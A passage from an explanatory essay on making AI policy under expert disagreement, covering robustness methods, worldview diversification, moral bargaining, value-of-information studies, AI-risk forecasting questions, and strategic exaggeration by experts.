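Info-gap theory, which Yakov Ben-Haim developed for engineering problems, also looks for a plan that is good enough in many circumstances, but it starts from a best guess. In the AI example, let p̂ be the government's best guess of the probability of catastrophe and L(a, p) the expected loss of policy a. The robustness of a policy is then

the largest h for which L(a, p) stays within the limit at every p no more than h away from p̂

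Suppose the guess is the experts' average of 8.4% and the government will accept an expected loss of up to 80 units. Safeguards stay within the limit if the guess is up to 5.6 percentage points too low, and the moratorium does so if the guess is up to 11.6 points too low. Adopting no new rules exceeds the limit even if the guess is right. If the limit is 70 units, the margins shrink to 3.6 points for safeguards and 1.6 for the moratorium, so safeguards become the more robust choice.

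Moshe Sniedovich objects that this method searches only around a guess, which is likely to be badly wrong under severe uncertainty. Suppose a city's best guess of its future water demand is 100 units. One reservoir design works if demand is between 90 and 110, and another if it is between 95 and 200. Info-gap theory gives the first design a robustness of 10 and the second only 5, although the second works over a range more than five times as wide. Sniedovich also argues that the method is a form of the worst-case rule, but Ben-Haim disagrees.

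Defenders reply that it is useful to know how wrong the best available guess can be before a plan fails. That is reasonable when the guess comes from good measurements, but less helpful when experts' estimates run from 0.1% to 20% and they disagree about which one to start from. In the AI example, the starting point can't reverse the ranking of the policies because all their losses rise with p, but few real problems are so simple. RDM avoids the difficulty by testing futures across the whole range, though someone still has to set the limits of that range.

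### Which futures, and which standard?

Counting futures does not avoid probabilities, because the count depends on which futures the analysts include. Suppose the government tests its three original policies at many values of p between 0.1% and 20%. It could space the values evenly or by ratio, so that there are as many between 0.1% and 1% as between 1% and 10%. It also has to choose the standard a policy must meet to pass. The table shows the share of futures in which each policy passes.

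| Standard | Spacing | No new rules | Safeguards | Moratorium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regret of at most 20 | Even | 30% | **87%** | 63% |
| Regret of at most 20 | By ratio | 77% | **97%** | 19% |
| Expected loss of at most 80 | Even | 40% | 70% | **100%** |
| Expected loss of at most 60 | Even | 30% | **50%** | 0% |

The moratorium and the policy of no new rules swap places between the first two rows only because the spacing differs. Spacing the futures evenly puts about half of them above 10%, while spacing them by ratio puts only about an eighth there. If the government ranks its policies by these counts, it in effect treats every future as equally likely.

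Mogensen and Thorstad (2020), in *Tough enough?*, consider arguments from decision theory and voting theory for what they call robust satisficing, the principle behind counting the futures in which a plan meets a standard. Each future can be treated as a voter who approves of every plan that meets the standard in that future. But analysts can include as many futures as they like, and nothing in the method ensures that those futures represent the possibilities fairly.

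RDM's defenders can answer that the percentages matter less than the description of where each policy fails. With a regret limit of 20, the policy of no new rules fails when p is above 6%, safeguards fail when it is above 17.5%, and the moratorium fails when it is below 7.5%, however the analysts space the values. The government can then ask its experts whether p is likely to be above 17.5%, which is easier to answer than what p is. This brings probabilities back in, but openly and only where they affect the choice. It is a good defence of RDM as a way to organise a debate, but it does not help a government that wants the method itself to choose the policy.

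The choice of standard can matter just as much. Raising the acceptable loss from 60 to 80 units changes the moratorium's score from 0% to 100%. Practitioners accept that no measure of robustness is always best, and they often agree on one with the parties while framing the decision. The parties should choose the measure before they see any results, as they should with θ in the smooth ambiguity model.

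Errors that all the simulations share are harder to deal with. Lima's 300 futures all came from one water model. The analysts had no local model of how rainfall becomes river flow, so they assumed that flow would change in proportion to rainfall. If that assumption was wrong, it was wrong in every future, and running thousands more would not have revealed the error. Similarly, every figure in the table above assumes that safeguards halve the probability of catastrophe. If safeguards cut it by only a tenth, they would not be the best policy at any value of p. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* recommends using several models, which helps unless they all share the same error.

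### Proposals for AI governance

Several recent works recommend such methods for AI, but none has produced tested results for an actual AI policy. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) calls simulation one of the most underused tools in AI governance and suggests testing regulations in simplified models before adopting them. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) argues that public policy cannot rest on a single forecast of progress to 2030, and proposes controls that governments revise as the evidence changes.

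A proposal published online in 2026 calls for exploratory modelling software, or a consultancy, to help AI policy organisations test their strategies in tens of thousands of scenarios. It cites no known work of this kind in AI governance. Its example is a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, where the right response might depend on what happens to the chip factories, what the United States has stockpiled and how other governments react. The proposal warns that governments and companies may keep the relevant facts secret, so signposts might give no warning until it is time to act. It also warns that if many organisations adopt the same model, they may all make the same mistakes.

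Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, applies the idea of prepared responses to coordination between organisations. AI developers have set triggers for their own safety measures, but these barely cover how companies, governments and operators of critical infrastructure would work together if prevention failed. Mengesha proposes a public registry of scenarios, where each organisation would file a plan covering what would make it act, what it would do and what resources it would commit. The registry's staff would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. Organisations might also post bonds and forfeit them if they failed to act on their own triggers.

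Regular exercises could show whether these plans fit together, even if nobody agreed on how likely each scenario was. Mengesha recognises that organisations might file plans they could not or would not carry out, and that the registry might choose the wrong scenarios. Mengesha mentions RDM as a model for this kind of preparation but does not simulate or test the registry.

*Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) comes closest to a test. It simulates an organisation deciding how much authority to give an AI system, using a rule that reduced the system's authority when its behaviour deteriorated and increased it when the evidence improved. The study stress-tested the rule in four artificial settings, with AI that was unreliable, noisy, improving or reliable. However, the rule updates probabilities by Bayes's theorem, and the study does not cover national policy or catastrophic risk.

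An RDM study of AI policy would need a model that connects policies to outcomes. Lima's analysts could model rivers, reservoirs and treatment plants whose capacities engineers knew. Nobody has a comparable model of how safeguards or a moratorium would change the chance of an AI catastrophe, so modellers would have to vary the effects of each policy as widely as they vary the experts' probabilities.

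## Dividing resources among worldviews

When experts disagree, a funder such as a government or charity that pays for research can spend part of its budget on projects that make sense if the worried experts are right, and the rest on projects that make sense if the sceptics are. A government choosing a single law usually cannot divide its decision in this way.

### Why estimates come in clusters

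An expert's estimates on different questions often come from a single worldview, a connected set of beliefs and sometimes values. The sceptics in the 2023 study, for example, expected the world to change slowly, and that expectation lowers the estimate for almost any disaster AI might cause.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, used "worldview" in *Worldview Diversification* (2016) to mean a set of highly debatable beliefs that favour a certain kind of giving. One worldview might favour charities for the world's poorest people, another the welfare of farm animals and another the prevention of global catastrophes. Such worldviews combine factual beliefs, moral views and opinions about how to handle uncertainty.

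In a 2018 update, Open Philanthropy said that most people fall into two camps on how much animals matter, and into two on whether the far future should dominate giving decisions. This was an impression, not a survey result, and AI experts may not divide so neatly. The wide spread of their estimates in the 2022 tournament could reflect a continuous range of opinion just as well as separate camps.

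### The case for backing several worldviews

Karnofsky begins with the case against dividing resources. In 2016, the best charity on GiveWell's list could save a year of human life for about $100, while campaigns against cages bought the equivalent of a year of hen life for about a cent. The campaigns do 10,000 times as much good per dollar if a hen's year matters as much as a person's, and none if hens don't matter. The two causes would be about equal only by coincidence, so it seems that a funder should make its best guess about which does more good and spend everything on that one.

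Karnofsky's main reply is that each extra dollar spent on a cause tends to achieve less than the last. As a rough guess, ten times as much money for farm animals or AI risk would achieve only twice as much. Suppose a funder finds ten worldviews plausible, and spending a tenth of its budget on the best one would do 5 units of good, while spending a tenth on any other would do 1. Spending everything on the best would do 10 units of good, while dividing the money equally would do 14. But if the best worldview were more than nine times as good as each of the others, spending everything on it would do more good. Karnofsky accepts that the argument fails when one cause looks better by orders of magnitude.

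Another argument treats worldviews as the values of different people. Before knowing who will be rich, these people might agree that whoever ends up with most of the money will spend some of it on the others' causes. Under the same rough guess about returns, the rich person would give up at most half of what the money could have done for their own cause, and everyone else would be far better off.

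Dividing resources also has practical benefits. A funder whose staff know several fields can change direction quickly if its views change. A mix of causes also makes it more likely that some grants will visibly succeed or fail, which helps the funder judge its own record. Karnofsky thinks these arguments apply to large funders, but not to someone who gives $100,000 a year or is confident that one cause is far better than the rest.

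By 2018, Open Philanthropy was putting more emphasis on the lack of a common unit of value. Suppose a chicken's life is worth at least 1% of a human's on one view and nothing on another. If the funder uses a human life as its unit, a 10% credence in the first view makes a chicken worth at least 0.1% of a human, which is enough to direct a great deal of money to chickens. If it uses a chicken's life as its unit, a human is worth at most 100 chickens on the first view and an astronomical number on the second, so even a 10% credence in the second view is enough to favour humans. The funder's beliefs are much the same in both calculations, and neither view determines which unit to use.

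At that time the organisation expected to spend at least half its money on improving the long-term future and planned to spend about 10% on "straightforward charity", meaning help for people in need that doesn't depend on speculative arguments. It has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving, explaining in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that the name reflects its growing work with other donors. By then it had distributed more than $4 billion.

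Coefficient Giving still divides its money among worldviews. Its *Worldview Diversification* lists four: global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific and technological progress, and one that includes animals. The organisation generally sets each worldview's share by how credible it finds that worldview overall, without a precise formula. It accepts that dividing its money this way will not maximise its impact by any single standard.

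### A budget of 100

In an invented example, a funder has 100 units to spend. It gives 70% credence to a near-term view, which counts only people alive today, and 30% to a long-term view, which also counts future generations. The table shows how much good each unit of spending does by each view's standards.

| Project | Near-term view (70%) | Long-term view (30%) | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
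| X | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Y | 0.1 | 1,000 | 300.07 |

A funder that maximises expected value spends everything on Y, even though it thinks the view that favours X is more likely to be right. As with the lone expert and the very large loss, one extreme figure decides the result. The calculation also assumes that a unit of good means the same in both columns. If the funder divided the long-term column by 1,000, supporters of that view would still prefer Y to X by the same ratio. But the averages would be 0.70 for X and 0.37 for Y, and the funder would spend everything on X.

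Splitting the budget by credence avoids this problem. The near-term view gets 70 units, which go to X, and the long-term view gets 30, which go to Y. The result is worth 73 by near-term standards and 30,070 by long-term standards, whatever the exchange rate between them.

Another project, Z, is worth 0.9 per unit on the near-term view and 900 on the long-term view. Neither view ranks it first, so a simple split gives it nothing.

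| Spending | Near-term view | Long-term view |
|---|---|---|
| 100 on Y | 10 | 100,000 |
| 70 on X, 30 on Y | 73 | 30,070 |
| 50 on X, 50 on Z | 95 | 45,050 |
| 100 on Z | 90 | 90,000 |

Spending everything on Z is better than the split by both standards. A funder that keeps to fixed shares therefore wastes money by the standards of every view it finds plausible. *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* (Sempere, 2023) considers two remedies. The funder can let the sides negotiate, or it can estimate the relative value of projects and shift money until the last dollar does the same amount of good in every cause and every year. The estimates require the common scale that Coefficient Giving doubts exists, so a funder that shares those doubts is left with negotiation.

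### Shares, delegates and bargains

Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, treat each worldview's share of the resources as property that its representative may trade. They imagine a donor torn between a theory on which creating happy people is good and one on which creating anyone is wrong. If the donor gives half the money to a fertility charity and half to a contraception charity, the two gifts cancel out. Representatives of the two theories would agree to buy bed nets against malaria, which is better than nothing on both theories. When no trade would help both sides, each representative spends their own share.

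In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) instead imagine a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to the decision maker's credence in it. If the 70 near-term delegates in the example outvoted the other 30, everything would go to X. To prevent this, the delegates negotiate in the belief that a lottery will decide, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes. Without a deal, X would have a 70% chance of getting the whole budget and Y a 30% chance, which is worth an average of 73 to the near-term delegates and 30,070 to the others. Both groups do better by voting for Z. The option with the most votes then wins, and no lottery takes place.

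But the delegates could also agree to divide the money equally between X and Z, which both groups prefer to the lottery and the near-term delegates prefer to Z alone. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, use a formula based on the work of the mathematician John Nash to select one agreement. It is the one that maximises

(u₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^p₂

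In this formula, u₁ and u₂ are the agreement's values on the two views, d₁ and d₂ are the values on those views if there is no deal, and p₁ and p₂ are the credences. Suppose the fallback is the 70–30 split. Spending everything on Z then brings gains of 17 and 59,930, for a score of about 197. Dividing the budget equally between X and Z brings gains of 22 and 14,980, for a score of about 156. No other way of spending the budget scores higher than spending it all on Z. Dividing the long-term figures by 1,000 would not change the choice, because it would shrink every score by the same factor.

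| Method | Inputs | Procedure | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional shares | Credences and each view's favourite project | Each view's share goes to its favourite | 70 on X, 30 on Y |
| Parliament | Credences, and how strongly each view favours each option | Delegates negotiate, then vote | Probably 100 on Z |
| Nash bargaining | The same, plus a fallback if there is no deal | Maximise the weighted product of the gains | 100 on Z |

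The fallback can be hard to choose because there is no real negotiation. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest several options, including doing nothing, a lottery between the theories' favourite options, and a point that combines the worst result for each theory. All of these lead to Z in the example, but in other cases the choice can matter a great deal, because the bargain can be more favourable to a theory that loses little under the fallback.

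They also doubt that the formula captures why people like to split their giving. When returns don't diminish, the formula rates a 70–30 split no higher than a weighted coin toss to decide where the whole budget goes, and few people who want to split would be content with the coin toss. In their 2019 draft, they tentatively judged bargaining inferior to at least one way of maximising expected value across moral theories. In the published version of 2024, which Kaczmarek and colleagues quote, they find neither approach clearly better.

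Funders can try these methods with the Moral Parliament Tool from Rethink Priorities, a research organisation. Users set their credences in various worldviews and choose a procedure for dividing money among charitable projects. In one example with equal support for each worldview, the result depended on the procedure: bargaining moved the money for fish to three other causes, maximin gave everything to chickens, and ranked-choice voting selected shrimp.

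### How many worldviews are there?

If each worldview gets an equal share, how a funder counts worldviews can change how it divides its budget. In 2018 Open Philanthropy defined four worldviews by combining answers to two questions, one about animals and one about the far future. It then suggested merging the two long-term worldviews because they favoured much the same grants. With equal shares, that merger would cut the money for long-term causes from half the budget to a third, even though nobody's views had changed.

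Weighting by credence removes the simplest version of the problem. If a funder splits a worldview with 30% credence into three identical variants with 10% each, their shares still add up to 30%. Splitting also makes no difference under the formula that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use, because the variants' powers add up to the original power. The version that Kaczmarek and colleagues use omits the powers and reflects credences only through the fallback, so splitting a worldview can change the allocation. In the example, counting the near-term view as three identical views would move 7.5 units from Z to X.

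Real variants are rarely identical, however, and someone has to decide which worldviews get any credence. A funder can at least make manipulation harder by setting its credences on the broad questions before anyone works out what those credences imply for particular grants.

### Choices that cannot be divided

A government cannot divide a moratorium among experts the way it can divide money, and some opponents of compromise in AI policy argue that half a moratorium might prevent nothing. For choices like this, Kaczmarek and colleagues give each theory a lottery ticket instead of money. Each theory's chance of winning equals the decision maker's credence in it, and representatives of the theories can make deals before the draw.

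This works well for the government's three policies. If each expert had a one-third chance of choosing the policy, the expected loss would be 23.9 units on A's figures, 50 on B's and 130 on C's. With safeguards, the expected losses would be 10.5, 35 and 110. All three experts would therefore accept safeguards over the lottery, while A would reject the moratorium and C would reject having no new rules.

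Sometimes there is no such deal. Suppose someone has 10% credence in a theory that requires killing one person to save two, and 90% in a theory that forbids it. The lottery would leave a 10% chance of the killing. Kaczmarek and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether that is acceptable, and propose instead taking whichever option the lottery would be most likely to select. That prevents the killing, but it gives no influence to a minority view with nothing to trade.

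The result can also depend on whether the decision maker takes choices one at a time or together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine someone with two choices and equal credence in two theories. On one theory, the first choice matters a little and the second matters a lot, while on the other theory the reverse is true. If the choices are taken separately, each is settled by a coin toss, which is worth 0 on average according to both theories. If they are taken together, the person can follow each theory on the choice that matters more under it, which is worth 9 according to both. A funder that divides its budget afresh every year can miss such trades across years. Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that people should consider together all the plans they are able to decide on now. This is sensible, but negotiating over the many plans a large organisation could decide on may be impractical.

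### Facts and values

Dividing resources in proportion to credence is hard to defend when the dispute is only about facts. Suppose there is a 70% chance that one vaccine works and a 30% chance that its rival does, and each unit of money spent on the one that works saves a life. Spending all 100 units on the likelier vaccine saves 70 lives on average, while a 70–30 split saves 58.

Diminishing returns can justify a split, but the shares should depend on the stakes and the returns as well as on the credences. If success with either vaccine would do equal good, and ten times the money achieved only twice as much, the best division would give the likelier vaccine about 77% of the money. If success with the less likely vaccine would do ten times as much good as success with its rival, with the same returns, the likelier vaccine's best share would fall to about 11%.

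Some philosophers think the same reasoning should apply to values, because it is inelegant to treat two kinds of uncertainty differently unless we have to. Kaczmarek and colleagues answer that lives saved by either vaccine can be counted on one scale, whereas it is deeply controversial whether rival moral theories share a scale. They also find it more attractive to look for a good compromise between moral theories than for the best gamble. These are reasonable grounds for giving each set of values a share, though they won't persuade someone who thinks the theories can be compared.

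Most worldviews contain both kinds of disagreement, and in 2018 Open Philanthropy planned to compromise. Worldviews that did well on expected value would get more money than their credence alone implied, but not all the money. Experts A, B and C are a simpler case because they disagree only about a probability. The government should fund whatever reduces the expected loss most, and C has no claim to a third of a research budget just for being one of three experts. The two ministers who put different values on a catastrophe each have a better claim to a share, at least for the part of their dispute that no evidence could settle.

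## Deciding whether to settle the dispute before acting

A government whose experts disagree can pay for research into which of them is right before it chooses a policy. The value of information is how much better the government can expect its decision to turn out if it gets an answer first. This is the most the answer is worth paying for, and the government can also use it to choose which dispute to study first.

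### What an answer is worth

Perfect information would tell the government exactly which expert is right. The standard calculation, which Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer set out in 1961, becomes this when outcomes are losses:

value of perfect information = min over a of E[L(a, i)] − E[min over a of L(a, i)]

L(a, i) is the expected loss of policy a using expert i's figures, and E is the average across the experts, using the government's weights. In the first term, the government must pick one policy for all three cases. With equal weights, it picks safeguards and expects to lose 51.8 units. In the second term, it learns who is right and then picks the best policy for that case, so it expects to lose (1 + 35 + 80) ÷ 3, or 38.7 units. The difference, calculated before rounding, is 13.2 units.

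Research may answer only part of the question, or supply evidence that merely shifts the weights. If x is whatever the government learns, then

value of learning x = min over a of E[L(a, i)] − E[min over a of E[L(a, i) | x]]

The inner average now uses the weights the government would have after learning x. The table applies this to each expert in turn.

| What the government learns | Best policy if yes | Best policy if no | Average loss | Value |
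|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether C is right | Moratorium (80) | Safeguards (22.8) | 41.8 | 10.0 |
| Whether A is right | No new rules (1) | Safeguards or moratorium (72.5) | 48.7 | 3.2 |
| Whether B is right | Safeguards (35) | Safeguards (60.3) | 51.8 | 0 |

The government should therefore check Expert C's claim first, even though A and B differ by a factor of 50 and B and C by only a factor of four. Requiring safeguards wastes 30 units if C is right and 9.5 if A is right. Each has a one-in-three chance of being right, so learning whether C is right is worth 10.0 units and learning whether A is right is worth 3.2. Learning whether B is right is worth nothing because the government would require safeguards either way.

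Even with perfect information about the experts, the government would still have only a probability of catastrophe. Learning whether a catastrophe would happen without new rules would be worth 38.4 units, almost three times as much as perfect information about the experts. Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement between the experts on their panel accounted for roughly half of the variation in forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the other half.

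A short study can be a waste of money even when one twice as long would be well worth paying for, because weak evidence may barely affect the decision. Suppose again that A, B and C put the yearly chance of a serious but limited accident at 20%, 40% and 80%. If the government could see one year's record for free before choosing, the record would be worth only 0.7 units, because even if it showed an accident, a moratorium would be only slightly the better choice. Two years' records would be worth 4.1 units.

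### The cost of waiting

The government has to subtract the price of the research, and any harm done while it waits, from the value of the answer. Suppose a perfect study takes so long that 10% of the total danger falls within the study period, and the government adds no rules in the meantime. The average loss with the answer rises from 38.7 to 45.5, so the study is worth 6.3 units instead of 13.2. If more than about 19% of the danger falls within that period, the government would do better to require safeguards immediately and skip the study.

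The government could also require safeguards during the study. If they added 1 unit of loss over that period, the average loss would be 42.0, which is lower than for waiting without safeguards or acting without the study. Requiring safeguards during the study has this advantage because the government can repeal them if A turns out to be right, but it cannot reverse a catastrophe. The advantage would shrink if the safeguards were hard to repeal or did lasting damage.

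*Adaptive Management and the Value of Information* (Shea, Tildesley and colleagues, 2014) shows how quickly an answer can lose its value through delay. The study concerns foot-and-mouth disease, which led Britain to cull around 7 million animals in 2001 while scientists argued over rival models. It simulated outbreaks across 188,496 farms, using four culling policies and three models of how far the disease spreads between farms. In two of the models, the cheapest policy was to cull animals on infected farms and on farms with dangerous contacts. In the third, based on the 2001 outbreak, that policy cost £1,901 million, while culling neighbouring farms as well reduced the cost to £1,162 million.

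| Weight on the 2001 model | Value of knowing the right model at the start | Value of learning it after a month |
|---|---|---|
| One third | £61.2 million | £20.1 million |
| One half | £45.9 million | £0.8 million |

These figures are optimistic because the researchers assumed that a month of monitoring would identify the right model and that changing policy would cost nothing. The prospect of learning also changed the best first step. With equal weights, a government that had to choose once should include neighbouring farms, but one that could revise its policy after a month should begin with the smaller cull, because it could expand the cull later but could not undo it.

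Information is also worth little to someone who cannot act on it. Shea and colleagues considered a measles outbreak in which nobody knew how many older children lacked immunity. Knowing this would have prevented up to 12% of cases if health workers could give about 35,000 doses a day. If they could give far fewer, it would have made little difference, because a campaign for older children would have taken too long.

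### Cranes, epidemics and the climate

Conservation managers at a Wisconsin wildlife refuge faced a dispute over why reintroduced whooping cranes kept abandoning their nests. By spring 2009, 41 nests with eggs had produced only one chick that survived to fly. *Which uncertainty?* (Runge, Converse and Lyons, 2011) describes a workshop where experts proposed 34 explanations, kept the eight they found most plausible, and weighted those by dividing points among them. Ten experts predicted how seven management strategies would perform under each explanation. The researchers averaged these predictions and scored each strategy from 0 to 1 on four goals, with breeding success counting most.

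Restoring meadows, which would give the cranes more food, had the highest average score, at 0.590. If the managers could learn the true explanation first, the expected score would rise to 0.707, an improvement of about 20%. Most of that improvement would come from answering two questions.

| Explanation | Weight | Share of the value of information |
|---|---|---|
| Biting black flies drive birds off their nests | 29% | 54% |
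| Too little food at the refuge | 23% | Less than 1% |
| Disturbance by people | 10% | 32% |

The food explanation was the second most likely, but testing it was almost worthless because the managers already planned to restore the meadows. Disturbance was much less likely, but if it was the cause, swapping the cranes' eggs for ones closer to hatching would score 0.740, compared with 0.363 for restoring meadows.

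One of these results depends on the experts' strange prediction that, if black flies were to blame, the managers would do best to stop removing eggs from apparently abandoned nests rather than kill the flies. Runge and colleagues suspected that fatigue, misunderstanding or the averaging itself might have produced such patterns. If leaving the eggs was no better than killing flies in that case, the value of testing the fly explanation would fall by about three quarters, and disturbance would become the first thing to study. The calculation is only as good as the experts' predictions of what each strategy would do, and it can't put a value on discovering an explanation that nobody proposed.

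The managers could learn most by trying strategies other than the one they expected to work best. They would learn little from restoring meadows, but leaving the eggs alone or swapping them would help them distinguish between the important explanations more quickly. Learning therefore meant accepting a worse expected result as well as paying for monitoring. In *Adaptive Management as an Information Problem*, Doremus complains that policymakers often require such learning programmes without checking whether the likely improvement justifies the extra cost.

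Disease modellers have found that the most visible disagreement may matter least when choosing what to do. During the 2014 Ebola epidemic in West Africa, people worried that published models gave very different forecasts. In *Essential information*, Li, Bjørnstad and colleagues (2017) ran 37 of these models for a population of 10,000 and got between 184 and 9,887 cases. They tested five measures, assuming each would change its target, such as transmission at funerals, by 30%. Reducing transmission at funerals was the best measure in 22 models and among the best two in 29.

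Learning which model was right would have cut the expected number of cases by 11%. Learning which structure was right, for example whether to model hospitals and funerals separately, accounted for 82% of that gain. Learning whether the epidemic would be large or small accounted for only 12%. The study did not include the cost of each measure, and a government that had to decide how much to spend might care more about the size of the epidemic.

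COVID-19 models showed a similar pattern. Shea, Borchering and colleagues (2023), in *Multiple models for outbreak decision support in the face of uncertainty*, asked 16 groups to assess four plans for reopening workplaces in an American county of 100,000 people. The groups' 17 models differed greatly on how many people would be infected, but they generally ranked the plans in the same order on health, and the researchers found no obvious uncertainty that would reverse the choice. The plans ranked in the opposite order on how many days workplaces stayed closed. Officials could not learn from more epidemiology how to weigh those days against lives.

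The project also found that part of the first-round disagreement was about the meaning of the question, because the groups had counted closed days from different starting dates. A single structured discussion was enough to remove that part.

Nordhaus and Popp (1996), in *What is the Value of Scientific Knowledge?*, used a probabilistic model of the climate and the economy to value earlier answers to the main uncertainties about climate change. They estimated that getting the answers a year sooner would be worth $1.5 billion to $2 billion, though the abstract of the journal version gives $1 billion to $2 billion. Answers about the damage from warming and the cost of cutting emissions accounted for 75% of the value. The dollar figures are now 30 years old, but the emphasis on damage fits the later finding by Millner and colleagues that the choice of damage curve largely determined whether caution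 about climate sensitivity mattered.

### Which questions would change estimates of AI risk

Nobody has a study that would show whether A, B or C is right about AI, so researchers have looked for nearer-term events that would change people's estimates. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt by the Forecasting Research Institute between May 2022 and October 2023. The institute asked 21 experts and three superforecasters what would most change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, and turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their minds. These estimates gave each question a score, where 100% means that its answer would be as informative as learning whether AI will cause extinction.

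A question about AI causing deaths on a large scale and meeting an ineffectual response scored highest, at 6.3%. A question about AI systems depriving many people of assets, votes or freedom of movement by 2030 scored 3.6%. The best popular question on existing forecasting sites scored 0.28%. Careful interviews therefore found much better questions, but even the best would leave most of the uncertainty unresolved. The sample was tiny, and the forecasts predate the AI systems of the past two years.

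The two sides would also learn from different evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* summarises the 2023 study of worried and sceptical participants. The worried group's top questions tended to concern alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The sceptics' top questions were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of harm, and theoretical arguments typically did not persuade them. A government that wants evidence both sides will accept may have to fund two research programmes.

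People may even disagree about whether an event should raise or lower their estimates. In *Conditional Trees*, experts thought extinction more than twice as likely if AI systems had first deprived many people of such rights. But in the 2023 study, the worried group would have lowered its estimate after a series of harmful incidents, mainly because incidents might provoke a strong response. Commenting below the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary of *Conditional Trees*, the researchers say that only four to six experts answered each question, and that the two kinds of incident may simply differ.

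All these scores measure changes in belief, which are a poor guide to what an answer is worth to a government. In the three-expert example, learning whether A, B or C is right would remove the same amount of uncertainty in each case, but the answer would be worth 3.2, 0 and 10.0 respectively.

The Forecasting Research Institute's later panel gave a median estimate for a catastrophe by 2100 of 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress, so knowing the pace of progress would help in estimating the risk. But with the invented costs used here, no policy beats safeguards at either 2% or 10%, so a government concerned with the whole century would gain nothing from knowing the pace. For a catastrophe by 2050, the institute reports medians of 1% and 5%. A government that counted only the risk up to 2050 would add no rules at 1% and require safeguards at 5%, so it would benefit from knowing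 the pace.

AI systems may make it easier to find good questions. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) asked eight language models to propose events that would shift the odds on 293 questions in a prediction market, where people bet on future events, and then measured how far the market moved when each event was settled. More capable models proposed better questions, but even the best only narrowly beat a baseline that used random dates. The models included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which newer systems have since overtaken. This benchmark, too, scores questions by how much they move beliefs, whether or not anyone's decision depends on those beliefs.

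### What other rules would pay

A government that doesn't simply average its experts' judgments will place a different value on learning which expert is right than one that does. The table gives each rule's score before and after the government finds out.

| Rule | Without the answer | With the answer | Most it would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight average | 51.8 | 38.7 | 13.2 |
| Smooth model, θ = 100 | 61.2 | 43.9 | 17.3 |
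| Smooth model, θ = 50 | 69.1 | 49.0 | 20.1 |
| Smooth model, θ = 10 | 72.1 | 69.1 | 3.0 |
| Minimax regret | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Worst-case rule | 80 | 80 | 0 |

Under the worst-case rule, learning which expert is right has no value. The government would impose the moratorium anyway, and the worst it could learn is that C is right, which would leave the expected loss at 80. It would therefore refuse to pay even one unit to find out whether it was about to waste 59. This is a serious fault in a rule for disputes that research might settle, although it depends on giving C's estimate all the weight. If every expert must have a weight of at least 20%, learning the answer lowers the worst expected loss from 73.0 to 55.2, so the government would pay up to 17.8 units for it.

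At the other extreme, minimax regret would lead the government to buy a perfect study at any price below 30 units, because a study costing k units leaves a regret of k whichever expert is right. At a price of 25, however, the average loss would be 63.7, compared with 51.8 if the government required safeguards without a study.

The statistician I. J. Good published a proof in 1967 that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision. Whatever the evidence turns out to be, the policy that is best given the updated probabilities is at least as good, by those probabilities, as the policy the government would have chosen without the evidence. Because this holds for every possible result, it also holds on average. The proof assumes that the evidence costs nothing and causes no delay, and that the government will update by Bayes's theorem and then maximise expected value.

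The theorem fails for some people who use sets of probabilities, because new evidence can widen a set whatever the evidence shows. Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman analysed this effect, called dilation, in 1993. It can arise when experts disagree about what an accident would mean. Suppose two new experts both put the probability of catastrophe at 8% and the probability of a limited accident next year at 50%. The first would move to 15% after an accident and 1% after a quiet year, believing that accidents reveal danger. The second would move to 1% after an accident and 15% after a quiet year, believing that accidents make people careful.

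Today the two experts agree, and the worst-case rule selects safeguards, with an expected loss of 50. Next year the set will contain both 1% and 15%, whatever happens. At 15%, the expected loss is 85 under safeguards and 75 under the moratorium, so the rule will select the moratorium. Both experts can foresee this, and both now put the moratorium's expected loss at 68. A government that knew it would follow the rule next year would accept up to 18 units of extra loss to avoid hearing the news. A government that weighted the two experts equally would keep its estimate at 8% and stay with safeguards, so the news would neither help nor harm it.

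One reply is that the government can commit now to safeguards whatever the news. Both experts expect that plan to lose only 50, and it works if the government can bind itself and its successors. Another reply is to choose a different rule. Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele argued in 2016 for preferring rules that permit people to avoid free evidence over rules that require them to avoid it. Maximality is permissive in this way, because safeguards remain undominated after the news and the government may keep them. Under minimax regret, the government would also keep them, because their largest regret is 10, compared with 51 for the moratorium.

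Defenders of sets of probabilities can add that the wider range accurately reflects that nobody knows what an accident would mean. That may justify the range, but not paying to stay ignorant. The government would do better to ask both experts, before an accident happens, why they would interpret one so differently.

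## When experts shade their estimates to sway the decision

So far the government has assumed that its experts report their true estimates. But Expert C, who puts the probability of catastrophe at 20%, can see that a government that averages the three estimates will choose safeguards. On C's figures, safeguards have an expected loss 30 units higher than the moratorium. Reporting 33% would be enough to secure the moratorium. Strategic exaggeration is reporting a more extreme estimate than one holds in order to move the decision. C need not have anything personal to gain from it. C may want the lowest expected loss, as the government does, but trust their own estimate more than the average.

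### How far the pessimist has to go

The table shows the smallest whole-number estimate with which C can secure a moratorium if A and B report what they believe.

| Rule | C's report |
|---|---|
| Average of the odds | 99% |
| Equal-weight average | 33% |
| Minimax regret | 28% |
| Smooth model, θ = 100 | 24% |
| Worst-case rule | 13% |
| Median | None is high enough |

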